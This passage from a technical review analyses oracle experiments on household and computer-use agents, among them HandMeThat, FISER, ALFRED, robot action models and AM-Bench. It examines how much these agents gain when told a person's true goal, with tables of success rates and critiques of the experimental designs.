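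In version 1, telling the agent the subgoal raised Level 1 success by only 3.5 points, even with a full view. With so few training episodes, the network may not have learned to match the subgoal's formula to an object in the room, in which case even an accurate formula would be little help.

### Which formula the network received

The results at Levels 3 and 4 are hard to interpret without knowing exactly what the formula contained, because Wan and colleagues use "subgoal" in two ways. In the task definition, it means a description of the object the woman wants. In version 2, they also label each episode with a "subgoal", meaning the part of her goal she is currently working on.

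With the misplaced items, the possible formulas would be:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The whole goal | Every sandal, every bracelet and every book is on the table |
| The current part of the goal | Every book is on the table |
| The object description | The woman is holding a book from the sofa |

In logical notation, the current part of the goal is

∃y, table(y), ∀x, book(x) ⇒ on(x, y)

which means that there is a table, and anything that is a book is on it. The object description is

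∃x. human-holding(x) ∧ book(x) ∧ on-sofa(x)

which means that there is something she is holding, that it is a book, and that it is the one on the sofa. In their later paper, Wan, Wu and colleagues keep the two ideas apart. They use "subgoal" for the part of the goal, such as having all the books in the box, and "robot's task" for handing over a particular book.

The network almost certainly received the object description in version 1, because Wan and colleagues describe the other label as new in version 2. They don't specify which formula they used for version 2 in either the paper or its supplement.

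If the network was given the object description, it knew which objects would satisfy her, so no ambiguity remained, even at Level 4. If it was given the current part of the goal, it knew that she was dealing with books, but not whether she wanted the one on the sofa or another on the bed. Her instruction would make this clear at Level 2. At Level 3, the network would still have to reason about her choice of words, and at Level 4, it might have to guess.

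The version 2 results with a full view fit the second possibility in one way. Success with the subgoal was 69.1 and 67.2 per cent at Levels 1 and 2, but only 30.4 and 31.6 per cent at Levels 3 and 4. A formula that left some ambiguity at the higher levels would produce this pattern. If the subgoal was given as an object description instead, the drop would need another explanation, such as harder goals.

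But the gap between the results with the goal and with the subgoal suggests the opposite. At least nine of the 25 templates in version 2 have only one part, such as putting every book in a box. For those templates, the current part of the goal is the whole goal, so both networks would have received the same formula. It would then be surprising for the network given the subgoal to have a success rate 43 points higher at Level 1 and 32 points higher at Level 2, where Wan and colleagues say many of the goals are simple. That network could still have gained a lot on the other templates, or learned better from shorter formulas, but an object description would explain the gap more easily.

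The network still failed 70 per cent of Level 3 and 4 episodes, and the two interpretations explain those failures differently. If the network had the object description, it failed because of trouble with steps such as reading the formula, finding the object and carrying out the task. If it had only the current part of the goal, some failures came from ambiguity that the formula left, and the experiment underestimates how much the network would gain from knowing exactly what the person wanted. Running the same network once with each formula would show which interpretation is right.

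### How much of the gain comes from resolving ambiguity

Because Level 1 instructions are unambiguous, any improvement there must come from something else, such as replacing language that the network reads badly. Level 1 can therefore serve as a control for the other levels. These are the gains from the subgoal in percentage points:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
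| Version 1, full view | 3.5 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Version 1, partial view | −3.5 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Version 2, full view | 38.7 | 38.4 | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| Version 2, partial view | −0.6 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 16.4 |

In three of the four settings, the network gained more on ambiguous instructions than on clear ones, which supports the claim that not knowing the subgoal was part of the problem. The exception was version 2 with a full view, which produced the most impressive numbers in the experiment. The network gained as much there at Level 1 as at Level 2, and less than half as much at Levels 3 and 4, so this setting provides the weakest evidence that ambiguity caused the failures.

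Subtracting the Level 1 gain from the gains at the other levels would give only a crude estimate of the effect of ambiguity, because help with reading and finding objects may not add the same number of points at every level. The levels contain different goals and, in version 1, different types of request.

The gain also depends on how well the agent can act on what it knows. Suppose an agent misunderstands 60 per cent of requests and completes 30 per cent of the tasks it does understand. It will succeed in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 per cent of episodes. If the experimenter tells it exactly what the person wants, it will succeed in 30 per cent, a gain of 18 points. An agent that misunderstands just as often but completes 95 per cent of the tasks it understands would go from 38 to 95 per cent, and its gain of 57 points is about three times as large.

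In this simple model, the ratio of the two success rates is more informative than the difference. Dividing the agent's success rate without help by its success rate with the subgoal, then subtracting the result from 1, gives the share of requests it misunderstands. For version 1 with a full view, this share is 48 per cent at Level 2, 71 per cent at Level 3 and 64 per cent at Level 4. So the network may have misunderstood most of the requests at the harder levels, even though telling it the subgoal added no more than 10 points. The same formula gives 56 per cent for Level 1 of version 2, where the instructions were clear, so "misunderstanding" must include reading a clear sentence badly. The model also assumes that the agent carries out the tasks it understood on its own as well as it carries out those it misunderstood once told the subgoal, which may not be true.

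An oracle experiment can thus show that a particular policy can use a piece of information, but its result isn't an upper bound for better policies. At Level 3 of version 2, Seq2Seq succeeded in 30 per cent of episodes with the subgoal, while people succeeded in 40 per cent without it. The later system by Wan, Wu and colleagues succeeded in about half of the episodes at Levels 3 and 4, also without it. A better policy might gain more from being told the subgoal because it could act on it, or less because it had already inferred it.

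### Removing the objects that don't matter

Wan, Wu and colleagues ran a related test on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They used the true goal to identify irrelevant objects and removed some or all of them from the room description they gave the model. If the woman was boxing books, for example, the description might include little more than the books and the box.

With only relevant objects left in the room, GPT-4 Turbo still succeeded less than 85 per cent of the time, and its success rate fell steeply as irrelevant objects were added back. Unlike Seq2Seq, it received no formula and no extra training, so the true goal could help it only indirectly, through the removal of irrelevant objects.

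Wan, Wu and colleagues attribute the failures in the nearly empty room to planning. They also examined 100 Level 2 episodes in which GPT-4 Turbo was prompted to work out the person's intention first. In about 20 per cent of them, it made a planning mistake, such as going to the wrong place for the object, leaving out a step or giving an invalid command. This matches its failure rate at Level 1 with the same kind of prompt.

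In other episodes, GPT-4 Turbo misunderstood what the person wanted. It fetched a radish for someone making soup because some soups contain radish, although none of the benchmark's goals connected the two. Removing irrelevant objects prevents this mistake because it removes the radish. The model also sometimes handed over an object that the person had already put in the right place. A book already in the box might still count as relevant, so some failures in the nearly empty room may have been due to this mistake rather than poor planning.

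The steep fall is hard to interpret because removing objects both gives away much of the goal and shortens a description that normally covers more than 200 objects. GPT-4 Turbo may have failed in the full room because it couldn't infer what the person wanted, or because it lost track of the relevant objects in such a long list. Wan, Wu and colleagues mention both difficulties, but their test can't separate them. A test that could would either state the true goal and leave every object in the room, or shorten the list without giving away the goal, by removing objects at random while keeping the one the person wants.

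## What other agents gain from being told what the person wants

In HandMeThat, telling Seq2Seq the subgoal sometimes raised its success rate by almost 40 percentage points and sometimes didn't raise it at all. Seq2Seq was a small network in a text-based environment, so other agents might respond differently. In principle, an agent should gain most from being told the true goal when the request is very ambiguous and the agent can reliably carry out requests it understands. It should gain little if either condition fails. Experiments from 2018 to 2026 on very different agents can be used to check this.

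### Older household and navigation agents

Misra, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping Instructions to Actions in 3D Environments with Visual Goal Prediction*, tested an agent that crossed a fenced field by following instructions such as to head for a blue fence and pass to the right of a well. One part of the agent marked the goal on an image of its surroundings, and another part steered towards the mark. The agent stopped close enough to the right place for 35.7 per cent of instructions when it predicted the goals itself, and for 94.6 per cent when the researchers supplied the true goals. The steering part had been trained on true goals, so it could already use them.

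People scored only 63 per cent on a sample of these instructions. "Head towards the boat" doesn't specify how far to go, so someone can follow it sensibly and still stop outside the permitted distance. Of the agent's 59-point gain, about 32 points lie above the human score. Misra and colleagues think much of the improvement came from removing this kind of ambiguity. With the true goal, the agent knew where it had to stop to be scored as correct, which the instructions often didn't specify.

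The same method did badly in a simulated house, where the agent also had to move objects and open cupboards. Giving the agent the true goals raised its score for handling objects from 37.5 to 41.1 per cent. People scored 100, and an agent that stopped immediately scored 37.5, presumably because some instructions involved no objects. The true goals helped little because the agent had hardly learned to handle objects.

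Later work on ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated rooms, separated the stages of a task more finely. An ALFRED task has an overall goal, such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine, and step-by-step instructions for reaching it. Zhang and Chai (2021), in *Hierarchical Task Learning from Language Instructions with Unified Transformers and Self-Monitoring*, built a system called HiTUT that predicts a series of subgoals, walks to each object and then handles it. They replaced some of its predictions with the correct ones and measured its success rate in per cent:

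| What HiTUT was given | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 25.2 | 12.4 |
| True subgoals | 29.0 | 14.0 |
| Correct walking directions | 75.0 | 57.9 |
| Both | 79.2 | 64.2 |

True subgoals added little because HiTUT could already predict them well from the overall goal, without reading the step-by-step instructions. They are easy to work out, since getting a clean mug into a coffee machine involves much the same steps in any kitchen. With only 5 per cent of the training data, HiTUT could predict the next subgoal correctly more than 90 per cent of the time when given the earlier ones. Its main problem was navigating to objects such as the mug.

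A system that was worse at planning gained much more from being given the true subgoals. In *Few-shot Subgoal Planning with Language Models*, Logeswaran, Fu and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a few worked examples and had it turn ALFRED's overall goals into subgoals, which an existing system then carried out. The agent completed 19.8 per cent of tasks in familiar rooms with the model's own subgoals and 37.2 per cent with the true ones.

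Some of these planning mistakes came from ambiguous words. In one task, the person asked the agent to put something on a "white table with shelving", and the model's top two guesses were a side table and a shelf. The room had neither, so the right answer was the dining table. Logeswaran and colleagues trained a second network to re-rank the plans using what the agent could see, and success rose to 23.9 per cent. This achieved about a quarter of the gain that came from giving the agent the true subgoals, without telling it anything about the person's intentions.

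Even when given the true subgoals, the agent failed 63 per cent of the time. People complete 91 per cent of ALFRED tasks in new rooms, so ambiguous requests can't explain most of those failures. The system that carried out the subgoals was evidently unreliable.

### Helping without an instruction

In Watch-And-Help, the 2021 benchmark on which Cao and colleagues tested their logical rules, the person says nothing, and the helper has only one earlier demonstration to work from. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes the aim as getting the person to her goal in as few steps as possible.

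An oracle experiment should measure how much time the helper saves the person, which is more informative than the success rate. She is working towards the goal herself and may reach it without any help, so even a helper with no idea what she wants can have a high success rate. Testing a helper that is given the true goal shows how much time there is to save. A helper given a random goal is also worth testing, because a helper that misreads her can do harm, for example by carrying off the plates she has just put out.

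*NOPA* (2023) removes the demonstration, so the helper has to infer the goal while helping. Each goal specifies which objects the person wants, how many, and where they should go. Telling the helper only that the person is setting the table would leave out details such as how many plates she needs. As in HandMeThat, how much an agent gains from being told the goal depends on how precisely the experimenter states it.

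### Commands that name an action, an outcome or a purpose

Two studies from October 2026 compared incomplete versions of a request with a complete one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, did this with vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written command into robot movements. They tested two VLA models, π0.5 and π0-FAST, and a related model, Cosmos3-Edge, which also predicts how the scene will look as the robot moves.

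Xu and Wu first had fifty students watch videos of a robot doing 15 tasks and write what they would say to get another person to do the same. They then counted how many of the necessary details each request mentioned. Every movement needs an action, an object and a destination. For tasks with one movement, the students wrote about 9 words and mentioned 95 per cent of the details. For tasks with three or more, they wrote about 16 words and mentioned 74 per cent. Instead of listing each movement, they also wrote things like "put all the fruit in the bowl".

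The researchers then generated similar requests for 120 simulated tasks and gave each policy ten attempts at every task with each form of request. A command could name the action ("Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl"), the outcome ("The banana should be in the bowl") or only the purpose ("I want to clear the table"). These are the success rates in per cent:

| | Action | Outcome | Purpose |
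|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 38.0 | 33.5 | 22.8 |
| Cosmos3-Edge | 33.0 | 29.0 | 19.5 |
| π0-FAST | 22.0 | 18.7 | 11.4 |

Naming the outcome lowered performance only slightly, because there are few ways to get a banana into a bowl. Naming only the purpose lowered it by 10 to 16 points.

Xu and Wu kept everything except the purpose as explicit as they could, to isolate the difficulty of inferring it. In the versions behind this table, the command refers to things by name, so the robot doesn't have to work out what a description such as "the bowl on the left" means. It also mentions each part of a longer task separately, so the robot doesn't have to divide the task up. The scene, the time allowed and the test for success stay the same.

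This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of working from a purpose, because a command that states a purpose also gives fewer details. By the researchers' count, it supplies one third of the actions, objects and destinations, while a full command supplies all of them. Commands that name the action but leave out the object and destination are a fairer comparison, since they also supply one third. π0.5 succeeded 26.9 per cent of the time with those, so about 11 of the 15 points it lost could be due to the amount of missing detail, and about 4 to working from a purpose. The figure for working from a purpose is 3.6 points for Cosmos3-Edge and 2.7 for π0-FAST. This split is rough, because the two kinds of command leave out different details.

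Some of the lost points may also be impossible to recover. Someone who wants a clear table might be happy to have the banana on a shelf, but the test for success would still require it in the bowl. Xu and Wu didn't have people carry out the commands, so we have no human score from which to judge how often the purpose was enough to pass the test.

The policies also did poorly when they were given the whole goal but had to divide it into steps. On tasks with several movements, π0.5 succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time when the command listed each movement and 13.1 per cent when it gave a collective description such as "all the fruit", though the two sets of tasks differ slightly. Seq2Seq had the same problem in HandMeThat when it was given the woman's goal but not her subgoal. People use collective descriptions more often as tasks get longer, although robots most need the steps listed on longer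 tasks.

A complete list of movements still didn't make the robots reliable. π0-FAST completed 8.2 per cent of the longer tasks when given the whole list and 19.5 per cent when given one command at a time. Returning the arm to its starting position between commands raised completion by another 11.8 percentage points for π0.5 and 5.8 for Cosmos3-Edge. Xu and Wu point out that the separate commands contain no new information about the task. However, the simulator decided when to move on to the next command, whereas a robot with the full list has to judge for itself when each movement is finished.

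### Vague and missing information in computer tasks

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran a similar comparison on agents that use a computer, with a wider range of gaps. They took 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio, setting permissions on a folder and summarizing access logs. For each task, they prepared a complete request and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or missing:

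- In a task about the goal, the complete request asks for the number of lines in a file. The vague version asks for "a suitable summary", and the version with no goal just says where the file is.
- In a task about context, the agent has to write a sales report. The complete request says which data source is authoritative. The vague version mentions "available" sources, and the last version leaves out both the source and how to submit the report.
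- In a task about constraints, the agent has to find times for a meeting. The complete request forbids it to open private profiles, the vague version makes the rule unclear, and the last version drops it.

Five models attempted every version: two from the DeepSeek V4 family, two from GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3. Each ran in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with information and carry out its actions. Three attempts at each combination made 20,160 runs. Nobody replied if an agent asked a question. An agent succeeded only if it finished the intended task and obeyed every rule in the complete request, including rules it had never seen.

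The figures are percentages of runs, except for the loss, which is in percentage points:

| Request | Finished | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded | Loss | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal vague | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 51.6 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 64.0 | 31.8 |
| Context vague | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 48.7 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 57.1 | 15.6 |
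| Constraints vague | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 42.8 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 76.5 | 4.9 |

Without a clear goal, agents mostly failed to finish. Unclear context made them search more, and when it was vague they processed about 69 per cent more text than usual. With unclear constraints, they finished nearly as often as usual but broke rules along the way, which someone who looked only at the finished work would not have noticed.

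The zero in the last row is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems. In the meeting task, the request omitted the rule against private profiles and told the agent to use any "readiness or validation material" that seemed useful. The descriptions of the forbidden tools also no longer warned that they exposed private data. An agent that followed these instructions broke a rule it had no way of discovering. The version with vague constraints is a better test of judgment because it still forbade the agent to retrieve secret material. Agents broke the rules in more than half of the runs with that version.

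In AM-Bench, missing information did more harm than vague information for all three types. But in a small test for LHAW, Pu and colleagues found that vague wording did more harm than deleting a detail. The vague requests in AM-Bench may have contained more information. An agent asked for "a suitable summary" at least has to produce something from the file, and a line count is one possibility.

Agents asked questions most often when the goal was missing and least often when a constraint was missing. This makes sense because an agent with no task can tell that something is wrong, but one with a task and the tools for it has no reason to suspect a missing rule. The losses also look worse than they are, because about a third of the failed runs with a missing goal included a question, and asking was reasonable.

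Huang and colleagues estimated how much those questions could have helped. For every run with a question, they substituted the same agent's average success on the complete request. If C is 1 when the agent asked and 0 when it didn't, J is its actual result, and F is that average, the estimated result is

(1 − C) × J + C × F

On this estimate, the success rate rises from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal is missing. It rises from 25.0 to 31.6 per cent when the goal is vague, and by about 3 points when constraints are vague or missing. The estimate is generous because it assumes one answer would restore everything missing from the request. It also ignores any rules the agent broke before it asked.

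How often an agent asked questions depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. When requests were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. The larger DeepSeek model asked in 47 per cent of these runs in NullClaw and 3 per cent in another harness, OpenClaw. If a model seldom asks in a study, this may be partly because of the harness.

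### Comparing the gains

Agents gained most when the request left a lot open and they could act on what they were told. Misra and colleagues' agent gained 59 points in the field, succeeding 94.6 per cent of the time once it had the true goal. The agents in AM-Bench did 52 to 64 points better on average with a complete request than with a vague or missing goal. They averaged 76.5 per cent with complete requests, though some combinations of model and harness did far worse. HiTUT gained only 2 to 4 points from being given the true subgoals because it could already predict most of them, and Misra and colleagues' household agent gained only 4 because it could hardly handle objects. Logeswaran and colleagues' agent gained 17 points, and Xu and Wu's robots gained 11 to 15. Both had a lot to learn from the extra information but often failed to act on it.

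A stricter test uses the simple model from the HandMeThat results, in which

gain = success rate when told × share of requests misread

Calculating the share of misread requests from the same two success rates would make the prediction true by definition. Testing it requires a separate estimate of the share, which a few of the studies allow. For Logeswaran and colleagues, the estimate can come from a separate check of the language model's plans. With 22 examples, the model's best plan matched the recorded one 48 per cent of the time, so the share is about 52 per cent. For HiTUT, the share can be estimated from its results without walking directions, then used to predict its gain from true subgoals when it has those directions. For the robots, π0.5's share can be used to predict how much the other two policies gain when the command names the action instead of the purpose.

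| | Share misread | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logeswaran and colleagues | 52% | 19.4 | 17.4 |
| HiTUT with walking directions, new rooms | 11% | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| HiTUT with walking directions, familiar rooms | 13% | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| Cosmos3-Edge | 40% | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| π0-FAST | 40% | 8.8 | 10.6 |

Four of the five predictions are within about two points. In new rooms, true subgoals added 1.6 points to HiTUT's score when it had to find its own way and 6.3 when it was given directions, much as the model predicts. In familiar rooms, giving it directions barely increased the gain. One possible reason is that true subgoals had also been saving HiTUT some wasted walking, a benefit that no longer mattered once it had directions.

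AM-Bench shows how much execution matters when agents receive identical requests. In OpenClaw, the smaller DeepSeek model succeeded in 88.9 per cent of runs with complete requests and 24.9 per cent with incomplete ones, a difference of 64 percentage points. The larger model succeeded in 35.4 and 17.6 per cent, a difference of 18 points. Its drop was smaller because it often failed even on complete requests, not because it handled missing information much better.

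A small gain can hide a serious failure to understand. On tasks with several movements, π0-FAST succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time when the command spelled everything out and 0.3 per cent when the command stated a purpose and grouped the movements together. The gain is only about 8 points, but the vaguer command eliminated nearly all of the robot's successes.

Contrary to expectation, some agents improved even when the request was already clear. Seq2Seq gained 39 points at Level 1 of HandMeThat, where the instruction was unambiguous, and π0-FAST more than doubled its success when it received the same commands one at a time. Both agents already had the information and did better when it came in a form that was easier to use. Replacing a sentence with a formula, or a purpose with a list of movements, changes the form as well as the content, so some of the gain in other studies may also come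 from the easier form.

A large gain from being told the goal doesn't mean that a better agent could have inferred it. People completed 91 per cent of ALFRED tasks and handled every object correctly in Misra and colleagues' house environment, so agents there have plenty of room to improve without extra information. In the field environment, people following the same instructions as the agent reached the right place only 63 per cent of the time, and much of the agent's gain came from information that the instructions didn't contain. AM-Bench has no human score, but nobody could have guessed the missing rule about private profiles from a request that encouraged them to look.

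## Whether inferring the intention as a separate step helps, and for which models

In the oracle experiments, researchers gave agents the true goal or subgoal. In ordinary use, an agent has to infer the goal itself, and a designer can make it commit to a guess before it chooses any action. Wan, Wu and colleagues built a system that does this, called FISER (Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning), posted in 2024 and published in 2025. The system first works out what the person wants, which is the social reasoning, and then how to fetch it, which is the embodied reasoning. They tried two versions, a small network trained on HandMeThat and a set of prompts for GPT-4 Turbo.

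### How FISER divides the task

The network is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its inputs are a description of the room, a record of the woman's actions, her instruction, and a record of the robot's actions so far. Seq2Seq receives the room description as running text, while FISER receives one token per object, a list of numbers that combines the object's kind, attributes (such as colour or dustiness) and location. The same token stands for that object in the record of her actions, so the network doesn't have to match names across two long texts.

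The network has nine layers. After the sixth, it predicts which object the person wants. This prediction replaces the person's instruction, and the last three layers choose the robot's next action from those the simulator allows at that moment.

An optional earlier stage, after the third layer, predicts her subgoal as a formula with four parts. "Every document goes inside a box" becomes (for all, document, inside, box). The formula then takes the place of the record of her actions. The network estimates its probability as

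P(Q, S, V, O) ≈ P(Q) × P(V) × P(S | Q, V) × P(O | Q, V)

where Q is the quantifier ("for all"), V the relation ("inside"), S the kind of object and O the destination. The formula assumes that S and O are independent once Q and V are known. Suppose the network thinks she is equally likely to be putting books inside a box or cups inside a cabinet. It will give a quarter of the probability to each of the four combinations, including books inside a cabinet, which it had no reason to suspect. In exchange, it has far fewer probabilities to learn than if it scored every combination separately.

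### The dusty document

Wan, Wu and colleagues wrote out one episode as an example for GPT-4 Turbo that also shows what each stage of the network has to do. In it, a woman goes to the cabinet, opens it and takes out a document. She carries it to the sofa, opens a box there and puts the document inside. Then she says, "Please give me the dusty one."

The room contains more than 30 dusty objects, including chairs, kettles, a hat and the box itself. Two documents are still outside the box, both on the sofa, and only document 2 is dusty. Her words could refer to any of the dusty objects, and her actions suggest one of the two documents, so only document 2 fits both.

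The subgoal stage should therefore predict (for all, document, inside, box), and the next stage should predict document 2. The planning stage can then easily produce the plan, which is to move to the sofa, pick up document 2, move to the human and give it to her. If an earlier stage had picked the hat, the plan would have failed even if the planning stage had made no mistakes.

### Training the stages together or separately

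Wan, Wu and colleagues trained the stages in two ways. In joint training, a single network of 5.1 million parameters learns to predict both the object the person wants and the robot's actions, so errors in the actions can also change the part that infers the object. In separate training, one network of 3.0 million parameters learns to infer the object, and another of 1.7 million learns to plan. The planning network is trained only on true intentions, but in testing it receives the first network's predictions.

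A planner trained this way has no training examples with wrong intentions, which could be a problem in tasks where it must detect and correct them. This matters little in HandMeThat, because fetching the wrong object takes the same skills as fetching the right one.

The object label adds no information to the demonstrations. In every demonstration, the planning program picks up the object the woman wanted, so a program can extract the label from the actions. But the label changes what the network has to learn at each step. When the demonstration begins with "move to the sofa", a network that predicts only actions can get that step right without identifying the object she wanted, but FISER also has to name the document.

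Naming the object first may also prevent a mistake described earlier, in which a policy goes to the table because two of the three possible objects are there, although the most likely object is in the sink. A network that picks the most likely object before choosing a route would go to the sink.

The subgoal formula is different because the demonstrations don't contain it. The simulator supplies it. In real households, someone would have to ask people what they were doing or label it by hand.

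### Results on version 2

These are the success rates in per cent on version 2 of HandMeThat with a full view of the room. The transformer's figures are averages over three training runs, and the robot had one attempt of four or five steps. Seq2Seq, which had 40 steps, is included for comparison:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 30.4 | 28.8 | 12.8 | 14.8 |
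| Plain transformer | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Predicts the object, joint training | 74.3 | 73.7 | 47.3 | 41.3 |
| Predicts the object, separate training | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Predicts subgoal and object, joint training | 61.0 | 66.7 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| Predicts subgoal and object, separate training | 72.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 51.0 |

The best evidence that the separate step helps comes from comparing the plain transformer with the jointly trained one that predicts the object. They have the same basic design and learn from the same demonstrations. Predicting the object added 18 points at Level 2 and 11 at Level 3, where the robot has to infer what the woman wants. It added nothing at Level 1, where she says it clearly, so the gains don't come from better fetching in general.

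Separate training helped mainly with clear requests, raising the Level 1 score from 74.3 to 89.0 per cent. Scores rose by only 0.3 points at Level 2, 5 at Level 3 and 1.4 at Level 4. Wan, Wu and colleagues suggest that planning and inferring intentions need different internal representations, so training one interferes with the other. Another possible reason is that the separate inference network made 40 passes through the training data, compared with 20 for the joint network.

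The subgoal stage helped only at Level 4 with separate training, raising success from 42.7 to 51.0 per cent. Wan, Wu and colleagues think it helps the network learn what people are likely to want when the evidence runs out. At Level 1, the stage lowered success from 89.0 to 72.0 per cent. The subgoal formula was wrong about a quarter of the time at that level, and because it replaced the record of the person's actions, the next stage had less evidence for correcting it.

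The largest improvement in the table came from replacing Seq2Seq with the plain transformer, which added 47 points at Level 1 and about 24 to 27 at the other levels, with the same training data and no intention step. The transformer had a better design, with one token per object and a list of permitted actions to choose from. Much of Seq2Seq's apparent failure to infer goals was therefore a failure to interpret the room and act in it, as its poor results at Level 1 had suggested.

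### What the network learned about the simulator

FISER's scores at Levels 3 and 4 are higher than the 40 and 30 per cent that people achieved, probably because it learned from about 104,000 training episodes what the simulated woman usually wants. Even the plain transformer, which has no intention step, scored 38.3 per cent at Level 4. (The human figures in version 2 are all multiples of ten, so they may come from as few as ten episodes per level, and the lead over people is less certain than it looks.)

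Version 1 can test this explanation because it lacks the timing rules that make the woman's next request predictable in version 2. Wan, Wu and colleagues tried the FISER network on version 1 episodes in which she asked for an object and had a type of goal that was included in the network's training.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
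| Version 1 | 89.7 | 63.0 | 28.3 | 40.7 |

The network fetched clearly described objects as well as before, but its success at Level 3 fell by almost half. It may have relied on the timing rules in version 2, or many of the version 1 episodes may have had no answer that the evidence supported. Either way, its Level 3 score depends heavily on when the simulated woman stops to ask. A real person asks for help when her hands are full or she can't reach something, and has no reason to wait until her next step is easy to predict.

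It also scores 7 to 62 points higher on version 1 than Cao and colleagues' logic-guided method. But the two systems were tested on different selections of episodes, and Wan, Wu and colleagues could not run the logic-guided method because its HandMeThat code was not available.

### Whether naming the right object is enough

The network's accuracy at naming the object is higher than its success rate. With separate training and no subgoal stage, the gap is about 4 points at Level 1 and 25 at Level 4. The robot appears to have often identified the object the woman wanted but failed to bring it.

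That is hard to believe, because the planner has the same job at every level. If it brought 95 per cent of correctly named objects at Level 1, it should not bring only 63 per cent at Level 4. When Wan, Wu and colleagues examined failures at Level 2, they also found that the trained network largely avoided planning mistakes and its remaining difficulty was choosing the right object.

The gap may come from how accuracy was measured. The network predicts the object again at every step, and its inputs include a record of what the robot has already done. Once the robot has picked up document 2 in the demonstration, predicting document 2 is trivial. If the reported accuracy is an average over steps, these easy later predictions will raise it.

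A rough calculation supports this. Let s be the success rate, and suppose the network names the right object with probability s until the robot picks something up, and always does so afterwards. Fetching from an open place takes four steps, two of them before the robot is holding the object, so the average accuracy is (2s + 2) / 4. If the robot also has to open a container, it is (3s + 2) / 5. The table compares the resulting range with the reported accuracy, in per cent:

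| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Accuracy expected from it | 93.4–94.5 | 84.4–87.0 | 71.4–76.2 | 65.6–71.4 |
| Accuracy reported | 93.4 | 82.3 | 76.5 | 68.1 |

The same calculation is accurate to within about three points at every level for all four versions of the network that predict an object. So the robot probably brought the object it chose at the start, and at Level 4 it chose the wrong one more than half the time. If so, the 25-point gap is not evidence that the planner was failing.

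### GPT-4 Turbo with and without the intention step

GPT-4 Turbo received no training on HandMeThat. Wan, Wu and colleagues gave it four prompts, each adding to the one before. The first contained only the episode and the format for the answer. The second added domain hints: a reminder to open closed containers, a list of the benchmark's 25 types of goal, and the dusty document episode with its correct actions. The third asked the model to reason step by step and say which object the woman was asking for before listing its actions, with the reasoning for the dusty document written out. The fourth also asked what she was doing overall. These are the success rates in per cent:

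| Prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode only | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| With domain hints | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| Names the object first | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Names the goal, then the object | 77 | 34 | 17 | 20 |

The figures are all whole numbers, which suggests 100 episodes per level. If so, each gain from naming the object could be due to chance on its own, but the combined rise across the three ambiguous levels, from 47 to 71 successes in 300, probably isn't. Success on clear requests stayed about the same, so the step seems to have helped GPT-4 Turbo in the same way as the trained network, though by less at Levels 2 and 3.

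It is less clear that the question about the object caused the improvement. Unlike the second prompt, the third also included an instruction to think step by step and an example of such reasoning. Asking the model to think step by step about anything relevant might have worked as well. Testing this would require a prompt that asked for reasoning without asking about the woman's intention.

Naming her overall goal added no benefit distinguishable from chance. The list of goals may already have given the model most of that information, because it included boxing up documents as a possible goal. The list also gave the model some of the help that CLIPS got from its list of possible gems.

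In the published version of the paper, Wan, Wu and colleagues classify 36 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's failures at Level 2 with the intention step as planning failures, 31 per cent as wrong intentions and 23 per cent as redundant behaviour, such as handing the woman something she has already put away. The extended version puts planning failures at around 20 per cent. The two figures agree if the first is a share of the 64 failed episodes and the second a share of all episodes, since 36 per cent of 64 is 23. On this reading, GPT-4 Turbo would still have failed in roughly one episode in five even if it had always inferred her intention correctly.

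Wan, Wu and colleagues emphasise that their small network succeeded about 70 per cent more often than GPT-4 Turbo with its best prompt, averaged over the four levels. This is weak evidence that the intention step helps, because the plain transformer, which had no such step, also beat GPT-4 Turbo with the step at Levels 2 to 4. A network trained on 104,000 episodes had far more experience of the simulator than a general model shown one.

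### Generated stories and pictures

In October 2026, Hosseynzadeh and colleagues compared FISER's prompts with their own system, CEMIR. For each of the woman's actions, one model writes a short description of the scene and another draws a picture of it. The agent then receives the descriptions and pictures along with the original text. The researchers checked a sample of 40 episodes by hand. These contained 498 actions, so CEMIR generates about a dozen pictures for a typical request. For 94 per cent of the actions, the description and picture were consistent with the facts of the episode.

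CEMIR is based on the idea that people understand situations partly by imagining them. But the programs made the pictures from the text, so a picture of the woman putting a document in a box adds no evidence about her. It could help only if the model can use the same facts more easily in a picture than in text.

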